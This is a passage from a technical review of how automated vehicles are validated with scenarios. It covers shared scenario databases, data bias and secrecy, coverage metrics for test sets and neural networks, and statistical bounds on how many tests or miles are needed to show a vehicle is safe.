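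Each operator keeps its own data and connects its database to SUNRISE's "federation layer" through a common interface. A tester could enter "motorway, cut-in, rain" once, receive matching scenarios from every connected database, and assign them to a simulator or a test track. Each new database needs one connection to the layer, so ten databases need ten connections instead of the 45 required to link every pair directly.

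Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, applied SUNRISE's whole process to a lorry that reverses into a loading dock by itself. But they used a stand-in for the scenario database, so we can learn little from their trial about how well a search across real databases works.

SYNERGIES, which runs until May 2027, extends the system. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, it adds measures of how complete the data is and how well the selected scenarios cover the ODD. It also documents each search so that someone can reconstruct it later, which would help an authority check whether a manufacturer left out a difficult group of scenarios. The project is also building a marketplace for tools that create and process scenarios.

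Searching several databases at once works only if their labels mean the same thing. SYNERGIES's format classes a wheelchair as a vehicle, like a car or bicycle. If another database labels wheelchair users as pedestrians, a search for pedestrians will miss the wheelchair users in data that follows SYNERGIES. SUNRISE has published a shared vocabulary that software can use to translate between labels, but translation can't add detail that nobody recorded. If one database records only "rain" and another distinguishes light from heavy rain, a search for heavy rain has to either leave out the first database's rain scenarios or include those with light rain too.

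Combining databases can also distort frequencies. Two databases may contain the same accident, and a database of selected dangerous events cannot show how common those events are. Testers can use the combined scenarios to look for failures, but they should estimate frequencies only from continuous recordings of known distance or duration.

### Regional and sensor bias

Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022) compared cut-ins and braking on Japanese and German motorways. The Japanese data came from instrumented cars and fixed cameras, while the German data came from drones. If the gaps between vehicles differ in the two datasets, the drivers may behave differently, or one method may measure gaps differently or miss some vehicles. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the comparison alone. They could record the same stretch of road with both countries' methods at once, and correct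 for any difference in measurement before comparing the countries.

Results vary by location even when the method is the same. Among the four intersections in inD, Schuldes and colleagues found fewer short times to collision and fewer close gaps at the one with a 30 km/h speed limit than at the other three, where the limit is 50 km/h. If an operator pooled data from many slow intersections like this one, the resulting distribution would underestimate how often dangerous conflicts occur for a vehicle that drives mainly on faster streets.

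One answer is to label each scenario with its source and fit separate distributions where traffic differs. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, the Japanese carmakers' guide, defines a cut-in specifically for Japan's motorways. *Comparison of Japanese and German data* (2022) treats this as a question for regulators, who need to decide which parts of a safety standard should be the same everywhere and which should vary by country. Another answer is to find and fill gaps in the existing data. ICCS, a Greek research institute, leads this work in SYNERGIES, using simulations and new recordings from vehicles and drones.

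### Commercial secrecy

Companies have reasons to keep their best scenarios to themselves. A recording can reveal what their sensors detect, and a list of failures shows competitors and courts where their vehicle is weak. CORDIS's *Real and synthetic scenarios generated for the development, training, virtual testing* records that even within the SYNERGIES project, a partner had to sign a confidentiality agreement before converting 100 hours of Renault's driving data. For the same reason, only one project member saw a presentation on the architecture of ADScene, a French scenario database.

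MOSAR keeps scenarios confidential by storing them in separate containers with restricted access. A company can also share a logical scenario without the recording behind it. The logical scenario is enough to repeat the situation but reveals less about the vehicle that encountered it.

Safety Pool encourages companies to share scenarios by giving them credits for their contributions. Companies can spend these credits on scenarios from the restricted section, but they cannot buy those scenarios with money. James reports that the operators score contributions on how unusual and how valid they are. A company could therefore earn credits with unusual scenarios that its own vehicle handles well, while keeping its failures private. Extra credits for scenarios that make several different systems fail would reward more useful contributions, but the operators would need to run those systems to identify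 such scenarios.

### Tests that developers already know

Developers can tune a vehicle to a published scenario, just as they can tune a detector to known test images. For example, they could adjust the braking until the car passes a test in which another vehicle cuts in exactly 10 metres ahead, even if it still crashes when the gap is 9 or 12 metres.

Khastgir rejects a fixed "golden set" of scenarios for all vehicles. At Warwick, software selects the logical scenarios that fit the vehicle's ODD, then chooses parameter values likely to reveal failures. SAKURA follows a similar approach. In the plan published by Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2023), users choose a functional scenario, set the speed, weather and road curvature, and download concrete scenarios within the foreseeable range.

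An authority could publish the ranges but draw the values only after the developer has submitted the final software. Tuning the car to the whole range would then be harmless, since the car is supposed to handle all of it. A car that fails in 10% of the range has only a 4% chance of passing all 30 of 30 random tests. But two cars would face different tests, so a small difference in their scores may be due to chance.

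Random values do not help if the developer has already trained the system on the same recordings. Shared databases inherently carry this risk. The EU, in its call for proposals (CORDIS's *Generation of scenarios for development, training, virtual testing and validation*), asks for a single database to serve development, training and type approval. As with the runway images, it would be safer to reserve entire locations for the final tests. Developers could use three of the four German intersections and leave the fourth to the authority.

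## How is coverage measured?

Testers measure coverage by listing what their tests should cover and calculating what share of the list the tests include. This helps them find gaps, since a vehicle can pass every test an authority selects without ever encountering a cyclist at night. The list may contain weather conditions, pairs of conditions, moments in a recording or neurons in a network, so a figure such as "95% coverage" means little unless testers specify what they listed.

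*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review from the SUNRISE project, repeats two older requirements, that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first requirement because there is no total to divide by, and the number of failures found fails it because nobody knows how many exist. Some published scores labelled "coverage" measure something else. The "ODD Coverage Score" in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) marks scenario generators from 0.1 to 1 on six criteria and averages the marks. The result is not a share of any total, and a generator with the lowest mark on every criterion still scores 10%.

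### Conditions and their combinations

The simplest list contains the values of each attribute of the ODD. Suppose an ODD has four attributes with three values each:

- Light: day, dusk or night
- Weather: dry, rain or fog
- Road: straight, bend or junction
- Other road user: car, cyclist or pedestrian

Four attributes (road user, weather, road layout and time of day) with three values each give 12 values and 3⁴ = 81 full combinations. Three tests can include all 12 values, for example a car on a dry straight road by day, a cyclist on a rainy bend at dusk, and a pedestrian at a foggy junction at night. Coverage of the attribute values is then 100%, although no test has a cyclist at night.

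A stricter measure counts pairs of values. The four attributes form six pairs, and each pair of attributes has nine pairs of values, which makes 54. One test contains six of these, so testers need at least nine tests, and these nine are enough:

| Test | Light | Weather | Road | Other road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Straight | Car |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Bend | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Junction | Cyclist |
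| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Bend | Cyclist |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Junction | Car |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Straight | Pedestrian |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Junction | Pedestrian |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Straight | Cyclist |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Bend | Car |

Suppose the vehicle misses pedestrians only when it rains at night. The tests include rain at night (test 8), a pedestrian at night (test 7) and a pedestrian in the rain (test 2), but never all three together, so the vehicle passes all nine tests. There are 4 × 27 = 108 triples of values, and each test contains four of them, so the nine tests include only 36.

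The result depends heavily on which list the testers use:

| Well-chosen tests | Single values (12) | Pairs (54) | Triples (108) | Full combinations (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 81 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) gives the general formula for counting combinations. With n attributes of v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ combinations of t values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the n attributes. One test contains C(n, t) of these combinations, or 1 / vᵗ of the total.

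Coverage of pairs can be measured in two ways. Total coverage is the share of all possible pairs of values, taken from two different attributes, that the tests include. Simple coverage is the share of attribute pairs for which the tests include every combination of their values. For example, a set of four tests with four yes-or-no attributes can have a total coverage of 79% and a simple coverage of 33%.

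A large number of tests does not guarantee that every pair of values appears. Kuhn and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had prepared the tests carefully but had not tried to cover combinations. For 18% of the pairs of variables, at least one pair of values was missing. A set designed to cover every pair could have done so with far fewer tests, because the number required grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

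Testers can decide how many conditions to combine by looking at how many variables were needed to cause past failures. A tutorial on combinatorial testing (SBA Research, 2019) reports that no observed software failure has needed more than six. The data came from browsers, servers, databases and other conventional programs. The tutorial suggests, based on a count of decisions in aviation software, that this is partly because programmers write decisions with few conditions. A neural network has no such written decisions, so the limit of six may not apply to it.

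Testers can also use combinations to compare two datasets. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a measure called set difference, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. A model trained to classify aircraft in images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did as well on the southern ones. The northern dataset contained 10% more of the southern dataset's pairs than the southern dataset contained of the northern dataset's pairs. In another experiment, retraining a model with a few images chosen to supply missing combinations improved accuracy more than adding the same number of images at random.

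These measures depend on listing the right attributes. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to check this, in which researchers leave one combination of attributes out of the training data, retrain the model and see whether it does worse on images with that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the time of day and the type of landscape mattered, but the maximum viewing angle did not. A dataset could therefore get a lower coverage score for missing angles that make no difference to the model.

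The testers must also decide which combinations are possible. If their tests include 45 of the 54 pairs, coverage is 83%. If they declare six of the missing pairs impossible, coverage rises to 94% (45 of 48) without any new tests. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of exclusions as well as the score.

### Scenarios in recorded traffic

A scenario database needs a different kind of list, because its operators want to know whether they have collected enough scenarios and whether they have overlooked anything in their recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask these as two questions:

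1. Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD?
2. Do they cover all relevant aspects of the driving data?

For the first question, they sort scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags to them, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". They then calculate

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, n is the number the operators want of each, and the sum runs over every tag in every category. Taking the minimum prevents a surplus of one kind from making up for a shortage of another.

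They propose three measures for the second question:

- Time-based coverage is Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × T), where M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t, and T is the number of moments in the data.
- Actor-based coverage is |A ∩ B| / |A|. A is the set of relevant road users, for example everyone who comes within 50 metres, and B is the set of road users who take part in at least one scenario.
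- Actor-over-time coverage is the average of tₐ / Tₐ over all relevant road users, where Tₐ is the time for which road user a is relevant and tₐ is the part of it during which a takes part in a scenario.

De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings with more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. They treated each of nearly 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, with 18 tags.

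With n = 10, tag coverage was 100%, so each of the 180 combinations of tag and category had at least ten scenarios. With n = 100, the counts in the paper's table give 96.6%, because nine combinations had fewer than 100 scenarios. The rarest, in which another vehicle moves right while the automated car is changing lanes, had only 12.

Time-based coverage was about 75% with n = 1. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe. An eleventh category, "no leading vehicle", would have raised the figure to 100% without any new recordings. The gap was probably harmless here, but broad categories can hide important gaps. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would always give 100% coverage.

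The actor-based measure was more informative. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane took part in a scenario. The score fell when the team included vehicles behind the automated car, because only one of the ten categories allowed for a vehicle that stays behind throughout. This suggests adding a category, such as one for another driver following too closely.

If operators add categories for rare events, the categories capture more of the driving data, but tag coverage falls because each new category also needs enough scenarios with every tag. False detections raise the time-based and actor-based scores, because a cut-in that never happened still counts as a scenario. All four measures can miss details that the recordings lack.

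*What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a measure similar to tag coverage for the data used to train route planners. The list of tags would contain the road situations that a planner should be trained on before testing.

### Criticality and complexity

A set of tests can cover every item on a list and still be easy to pass. For example, the nine tests above would include all 54 pairs even if every other road user stayed 50 metres away. The SUNRISE review therefore treats coverage as one of six kinds of measure, along with criticality, complexity, completeness, diversity and exposure (how often a scenario occurs in traffic).

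Criticality is how dangerous a scenario is. De Gelder and colleagues describe measures based on time and braking, such as time to collision, as well as measures based on the energy of a crash, on uncertainty about what other road users will do, and on combinations of these. Two scenarios with the same time to collision can differ greatly in energy, since a crash at 60 km/h involves four times the kinetic energy of one at 30 km/h.

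Complexity is how demanding a scenario is. One measure for human drivers adds the number of actions the driver must take to the number of ways to perform the task, then multiplies the sum by the number of external stimuli. If a driver must take one action, has two ways to perform it and faces one stimulus, the score is (1 + 2) × 1 = 3. With five stimuli it is 15. The score does not depend on how close anyone is to a collision. Other measures use weighted sums of factors such as weather and traffic, models trained on people's ratings, or entropy, which measures how unpredictable the other road users are.

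Human ratings may not reliably indicate which scenarios are difficult for an automated vehicle. People would rate an empty road with a shadow across it as trivial, but the shadow could make the vehicle brake. The weights in a weighted sum may be hard to choose, and the choice can change which scenarios rank highest.

De Gelder and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, and that even a clear score needs interpretation. For example, coverage may be low because the list of situations to cover includes an impossible one, such as rain inside a tunnel. Testers could also report coverage separately for mild and critical scenarios, which would show whether a test set covers some conditions only in their mild form.

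### Continuous ranges

Speeds and gaps are continuous, so testers usually divide each range into intervals and count the intervals they have tested. Suppose they use ten intervals for speed and ten for the gap. They could test the lowest speed with the smallest gap, the next speed with the next gap, and so on. Ten tests would cover every interval of both ranges, but only 10 of the 100 combinations. They would miss high speed with a small gap, which is probably the most dangerous combination.

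Published methods can also overlook combinations of parameters. *Operational Design Domain Driven Coverage for the Safety Argument* (2023) divides an ODD into logical scenarios and calculates coverage from their parameters but, according to the SUNRISE review, considers each continuous parameter separately.

Coverage also depends on the width of the intervals. If the testers halve it, their ten tests cover at most half of each range. Wider intervals raise the score, but testers can miss a failure because one passing test counts for the whole interval. Narrower intervals reduce this risk but require many more runs, as with the cut-in grid.

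Another method represents each scenario as an ellipsoid, a rounded region around its parameter values, instead of using fixed intervals. It measures the space that all the ellipsoids cover and divides this by an estimate of the total space that scenarios could ever cover, which gives a percentage. The estimate is based on how quickly the covered space grows as scenarios are added. This method handles combinations of parameters, but its result depends on the estimated total. The formula also reaches 100% only with infinite data, so it does not meet the second requirement in the SUNRISE review.

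### Transitions in a formal model

Tests can achieve complete coverage of a formal model, such as the street grid that the PRISSMA partners used to generate scenarios. Coverage is then the share of the model's transitions, or steps from one state to another, that the tests use.

Régnier and colleagues describe a way to reach 100% transition coverage automatically. Software looks for a transition that no test uses, finds a sequence of moves that leads to it, and turns that sequence into a new test purpose. It then generates tests for that purpose and repeats the search until every transition has a test. The software can also start from existing tests and identify test purposes that add no coverage.

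Full transition coverage does not test every order of events. If the brakes overheat on the third emergency stop in a row, a test with a single emergency stop covers the transition to emergency braking but misses the failure.

### Neurons

In conventional software, testers often measure what share of the program's code their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, because the same code runs for every image. Researchers have therefore tried counting neurons instead:

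neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold, often zero. In 2017, a tool called DeepXplore introduced the first such criterion, which is easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that further corner cases turned up after coverage had reached 100%. Later criteria are stricter. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach, so a network with 1,000 neurons and ten sections per neuron has 10,000 sections to cover.

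A more basic flaw in the comparison with code is that a neural network has no clearly defined failure mode, as Régnier and colleagues point out. A conventional program often handles errors in separate parts of its code, so testers can check that their tests reach those parts. But a neural network may activate much the same neurons when it recognises a pedestrian as when it misses one.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults, using four datasets and five networks. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so that images failing for the same reason would count only once. On natural images, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults. Researchers had mostly validated coverage criteria on adversarial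 images, which are altered to fool the network, and those results did not carry over to natural images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success measuring the diversity of the images themselves. They used a separate network to describe each image as a list of numbers, and calculated the volume that these lists span together. The volume is close to zero for near-copies and grows as the images become more different. This measure correlated with the number of faults, and it does not require access to the network under test. Testers can use it to choose between two sets of images, but not to decide when they have finished, because it gives no percentage.

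Neuron coverage may still be useful for generating tests. In a replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found coverage-based methods less effective than gradient-based ones, which use the network's mathematics to work out how to change an input. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-based methods had uncovered. The two approaches apparently find different weaknesses, so testers have a reason to use both if they can.

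More elaborate criteria have created new problems. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, replaces the threshold with the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra tests can lower the Neural Coverage score. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

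The criterion's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +10 and −10 come first, the software ignores the other two and the score is 100, but if they come last, it keeps all four and the score is 62.5. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add tests, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. The original neuron coverage meets all three conditions, but it does not predict how many faults the tests will find.

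### What the list leaves out

The main objection to coverage is that testers can cover every item on a list without learning anything about what the list omits. Sahu and Carlan's railway images, for example, covered nearly every pair of labels but included no fog.

A low coverage score is more informative than a high one. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as a part of the input space where nobody has shown that the system works correctly. If a tenth of the pairs of parameter values are missing, the testers know there is a gap in their testing. But this figure does not give the probability of failure, because the missing pairs may occur every day or almost never. Estimating how often a vehicle will meet something new requires a statistical method.

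Testers can find some omissions by comparing their list with data collected independently of it. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represented each traffic scene as a graph, in which points are road users and lines show who is following, beside or facing whom. They defined 18 common patterns, such as a cut-in or a line of cars, and used software to search for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from US cities and 2,050 simulated ones. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. A count of completed patterns would not have revealed that the other 38% fit none of them.

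They also compared the simulated scenes with the recorded ones:

| Situation | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection (the vehicle ahead leaves the lane) | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The simulated scenes came from a script that generated traffic largely at random, so these gaps do not show that the simulator can't produce such situations. Its users can use the gaps to identify specific scenarios to add. Some gaps appeared only within a pattern. In one common pattern, for example, simulated vehicles in the next lane rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s, although vehicles in the recordings often did.

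Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to place similar scenes close together, which lets testers look for unusual scenes without defining patterns first. But the graphs contain only positions, speeds, types of road user and similar details, not weather or light, so neither method could have found the missing fog. The objection therefore still holds for anything absent from both the list and the data used to check it.

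### Progress since PRISSMA

In 2024, Régnier and colleagues from the PRISSMA project called coverage of the scenario space "an open research problem" and offered only a guide to good practice. In their proposed validation protocol, they recommend generating scenarios from formal models and using metamorphic tests, and add that coverage metrics have "limited usefulness". Later evidence supports that remark for neuron coverage, which they had just discussed, but it seems too harsh for measures of scenarios and conditions, which have since helped researchers find specific gaps.

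More recent work also checks whether a test contained what the testers requested. This matters for simulators that use generative AI, because a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities: the conditions that testers request, those that appear in the simulation, and those with valid evidence. Valid coverage is the share of requested conditions that have valid evidence. If testers request 100 conditions, 80 appear, and 20 of those appear only in runs spoiled by simulator errors, valid coverage is 60%.

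The difference can be large. Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, most of them hard braking and the rest collisions. They classed 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
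| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov (coverage, risk, realism and validity) | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing by coverage alone wasted more than half of the tests. WM-Cov's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the selection formula penalised events already labelled as artefacts, and in practice someone has to label them first. In an audit of 141 cases, the labels matched exactly in only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over duplicates, although they agreed on the artefacts.

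Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from a generative driving simulator, and 304 ran in full. A coverage figure based on requests would have counted all 360. For one driving system, 84 of 90 five-second runs were complete, but only 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds were.

None of this work establishes how much coverage is enough. In 2024, de Gelder and colleagues left suitable thresholds to future research and noted that reaching 100% on every measure is not always practical or necessary. They also left open how to measure whether the ODD itself matches the conditions a vehicle will meet in service. If the designers exclude fog from the ODD, the tests can cover the whole ODD without including fog, but the vehicle may still drive into it.

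## How many tests are enough?

A coverage ratio describes what the tests included but not how often the vehicle will fail. To decide when to stop, testers need a limit on the failure rate and a statistical rule for showing that the vehicle stays below it. The simplest rule applies to a vehicle that has passed every test.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a vehicle fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The probability that it passes all n tests is

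(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, the largest failure rate that remains plausible is

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 cut-ins without a crash, testers can say with 95% confidence that the vehicle crashes in at most 1% of such cut-ins. The 1% comes from dividing 3 by the number of cut-ins tested. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 if the vehicle crashes once, and 6.3 if it crashes twice.

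The 95% is the chance that a vehicle just over the limit would fail the test, not the chance that a vehicle that passes is within the limit. A vehicle that crashes in just over 1% of cut-ins has almost a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a manufacturer that entered 20 such vehicles could expect one to pass. The rule also fails many vehicles that are within the limit. A vehicle whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

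### How far a fleet would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this bound to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take 12.5 years.

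A real fleet will cause some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure its rate and to show that it beats human drivers:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
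| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. A safer fleet has to drive further before it causes that many, so its death rate is harder to measure.

A fleet of 100 cars now looks small. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. But operators can usually deploy that many driverless cars only after approval, so a large fleet is more useful for monitoring cars in service than for deciding whether to approve them.

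The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. A mile on an empty motorway counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time, so a developer could build up miles without a failure by choosing easy roads. The result applies in service only if the test miles have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the miles driven in service. The human benchmark is uncertain too. It includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, and it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

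The bound also applies to only one version of the software. If a developer updates the software after 200 million clean miles, the update may have introduced a fault that was not there when those miles were driven. In a University of York example based on German crash figures, a developer must drive 11.6 million km without a collision to show an average of 3.85 million km between collisions, and the count starts again after every change to the driving function or its environment.

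*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that updates break the assumption of a constant failure rate, but says a constant rate can still be a useful approximation. That seems reasonable for a small correction to ordinary code, but less so for a retrained network, which can get worse at cases it used to handle. Assessors can also use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with limited prior knowledge and draws the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both. Zhao and colleagues regard the choice of prior knowledge for automated vehicles as an open problem.

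Testers can reduce the distance they must drive by counting an event more common than deaths. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain an example from ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. In it, an emergency-braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one such collision every 2 million km (an invented figure), testers would need to drive 6 million km without needless braking to show that the system meets this limit. The limit is cautious because needless braking doesn't always cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed other ways to reduce the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing.

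### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Most kilometres are uneventful, so testers can save effort by running only the situations in which something could go wrong. They then have to weight each result by how often the situation occurs, as in Op den Camp and de Gelder's risk estimate:

risk = Σ exposure × probability of a crash × severity

In this invented example, exposure is the number of times a scenario occurs per million km, and severity is the average number of serious injuries per crash.

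| Scenario | Exposure | Probability of a crash | Severity | Serious injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in at a short distance | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Large object lies in the lane | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Total | | | | 0.010 |

The total is one serious injury per 100 million km. To show by driving alone that a vehicle stays within this limit, testers would need 300 million km without a serious injury. With scenarios, they can run each one

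3 × exposure × severity / limit

times, which comes to 30,000 cut-ins, 7,500 pedestrians and 120 objects. If the vehicle's total risk were above the limit, the chance of no crash in these 37,620 runs would be below 5%, however the risk was divided among the three scenarios. The vehicle in the table is exactly at the limit and would crash about three times on average.

This saving depends on the exposure figures. Suppose the testers counted two large objects in a recording of one million km. With a count that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per million km (a 95% interval). At 7.2, objects alone would cause 0.014 serious injuries per million km, and the total would be 0.020, twice the limit, with the same vehicle and the same test results. If the recording contained no objects, the testers might leave the scenario out and calculate a total of 0.006.

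The calculation also assumes that the severity figures are right, that testers draw speeds and distances as often as they occur in traffic, and that the simulator is accurate. Importance sampling lets testers draw these values at different frequencies, but they still need to know how often the values occur in traffic.

Scenario tests don't always find more faults than random driving. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare the two. Suppose testers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 scenarios, and a fault appears in 1% of the variants of just one scenario. With 100 tests of that scenario, they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the scenario makes up 0.1% of traffic, 10,000 random tests would include it only about ten times and have about a 10% chance of finding the fault. But if it makes up 20%, they would include it about 2,000 times and almost certainly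 find the fault.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing many such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The weighted sum leaves out scenarios that nobody has recorded. De Gelder and colleagues treat the completeness of driving data as a separate question from coverage and leave it to future work, but statistical methods can partly answer it.

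Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed one that needs only a log of events. The probability that the next event will be of a new type is roughly

number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose test drivers log 2,000 unusual events in 100,000 km, and 60 types of event appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 60 / 2,000, or 3%, because each of those 60 events would have been new to the drivers even if they had already seen the other 1,999. With one unusual event every 50 km on average, they should expect a new type about every 1,700 km.

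The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are. It also depends on how finely the testers divide events into types. If they split "animal on the road" into species, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though nothing on the road has changed.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete the album. Their method has four steps:

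1. Count how often each known scenario type occurs in recorded traffic.
2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability such as 1 in 10,000, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that completes the collection in 95% or 99% of the repetitions.

Data collection can stop if the real recordings contain more scenarios than the method requires and no new scenario type has appeared. For an invented motorway dataset with 45 types and 50,000 recorded scenarios, the method required 46,561 scenarios at the 99% level for a new type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the dataset was large enough. For a type ten times rarer, the method required 512,982 scenarios.

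The number of known types made little difference. With an imaginary type occurring at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% threshold, a dataset with 15 types needed 2,991 scenarios and one with 45 types needed 3,001. Both figures are almost equal to the zero-failure bound of 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. The simulation adds information beyond this bound mainly when some known types are rarer than the imaginary one.

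The method also accounts for only one missing type. If 100 unseen types each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of missing at least one of them in 46,561 scenarios would be about 60%, compared with 1% for a single type. Hauer and colleagues add that the samples must be independent, and that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that there may be too many rare events for testers to find and fix. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and tests both for a billion miles:

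| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Result of fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of problem, the developers would fix about a thousand of them and the vehicle would be almost as dangerous as before. A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare events together make up much of the risk. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, also holds that the tail dominates the safety risk. It points out that a vehicle can have an acceptable average time between failures and still fail every time it meets some rare scene.

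A heavy tail makes it hopeless to complete a list of scenarios. In Koopman's example, seeing all 100,000 kinds of surprise would take about 1.2 trillion miles by the coupon-collector calculation. Testers could still estimate how much they had missed. Almost all of the thousand surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would correctly put the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at about 99%. Testers could also measure the overall rate of one surprise per million miles without knowing the kinds. They would then know how dangerous the vehicle was, but could not make it safe by fixing what they had found.

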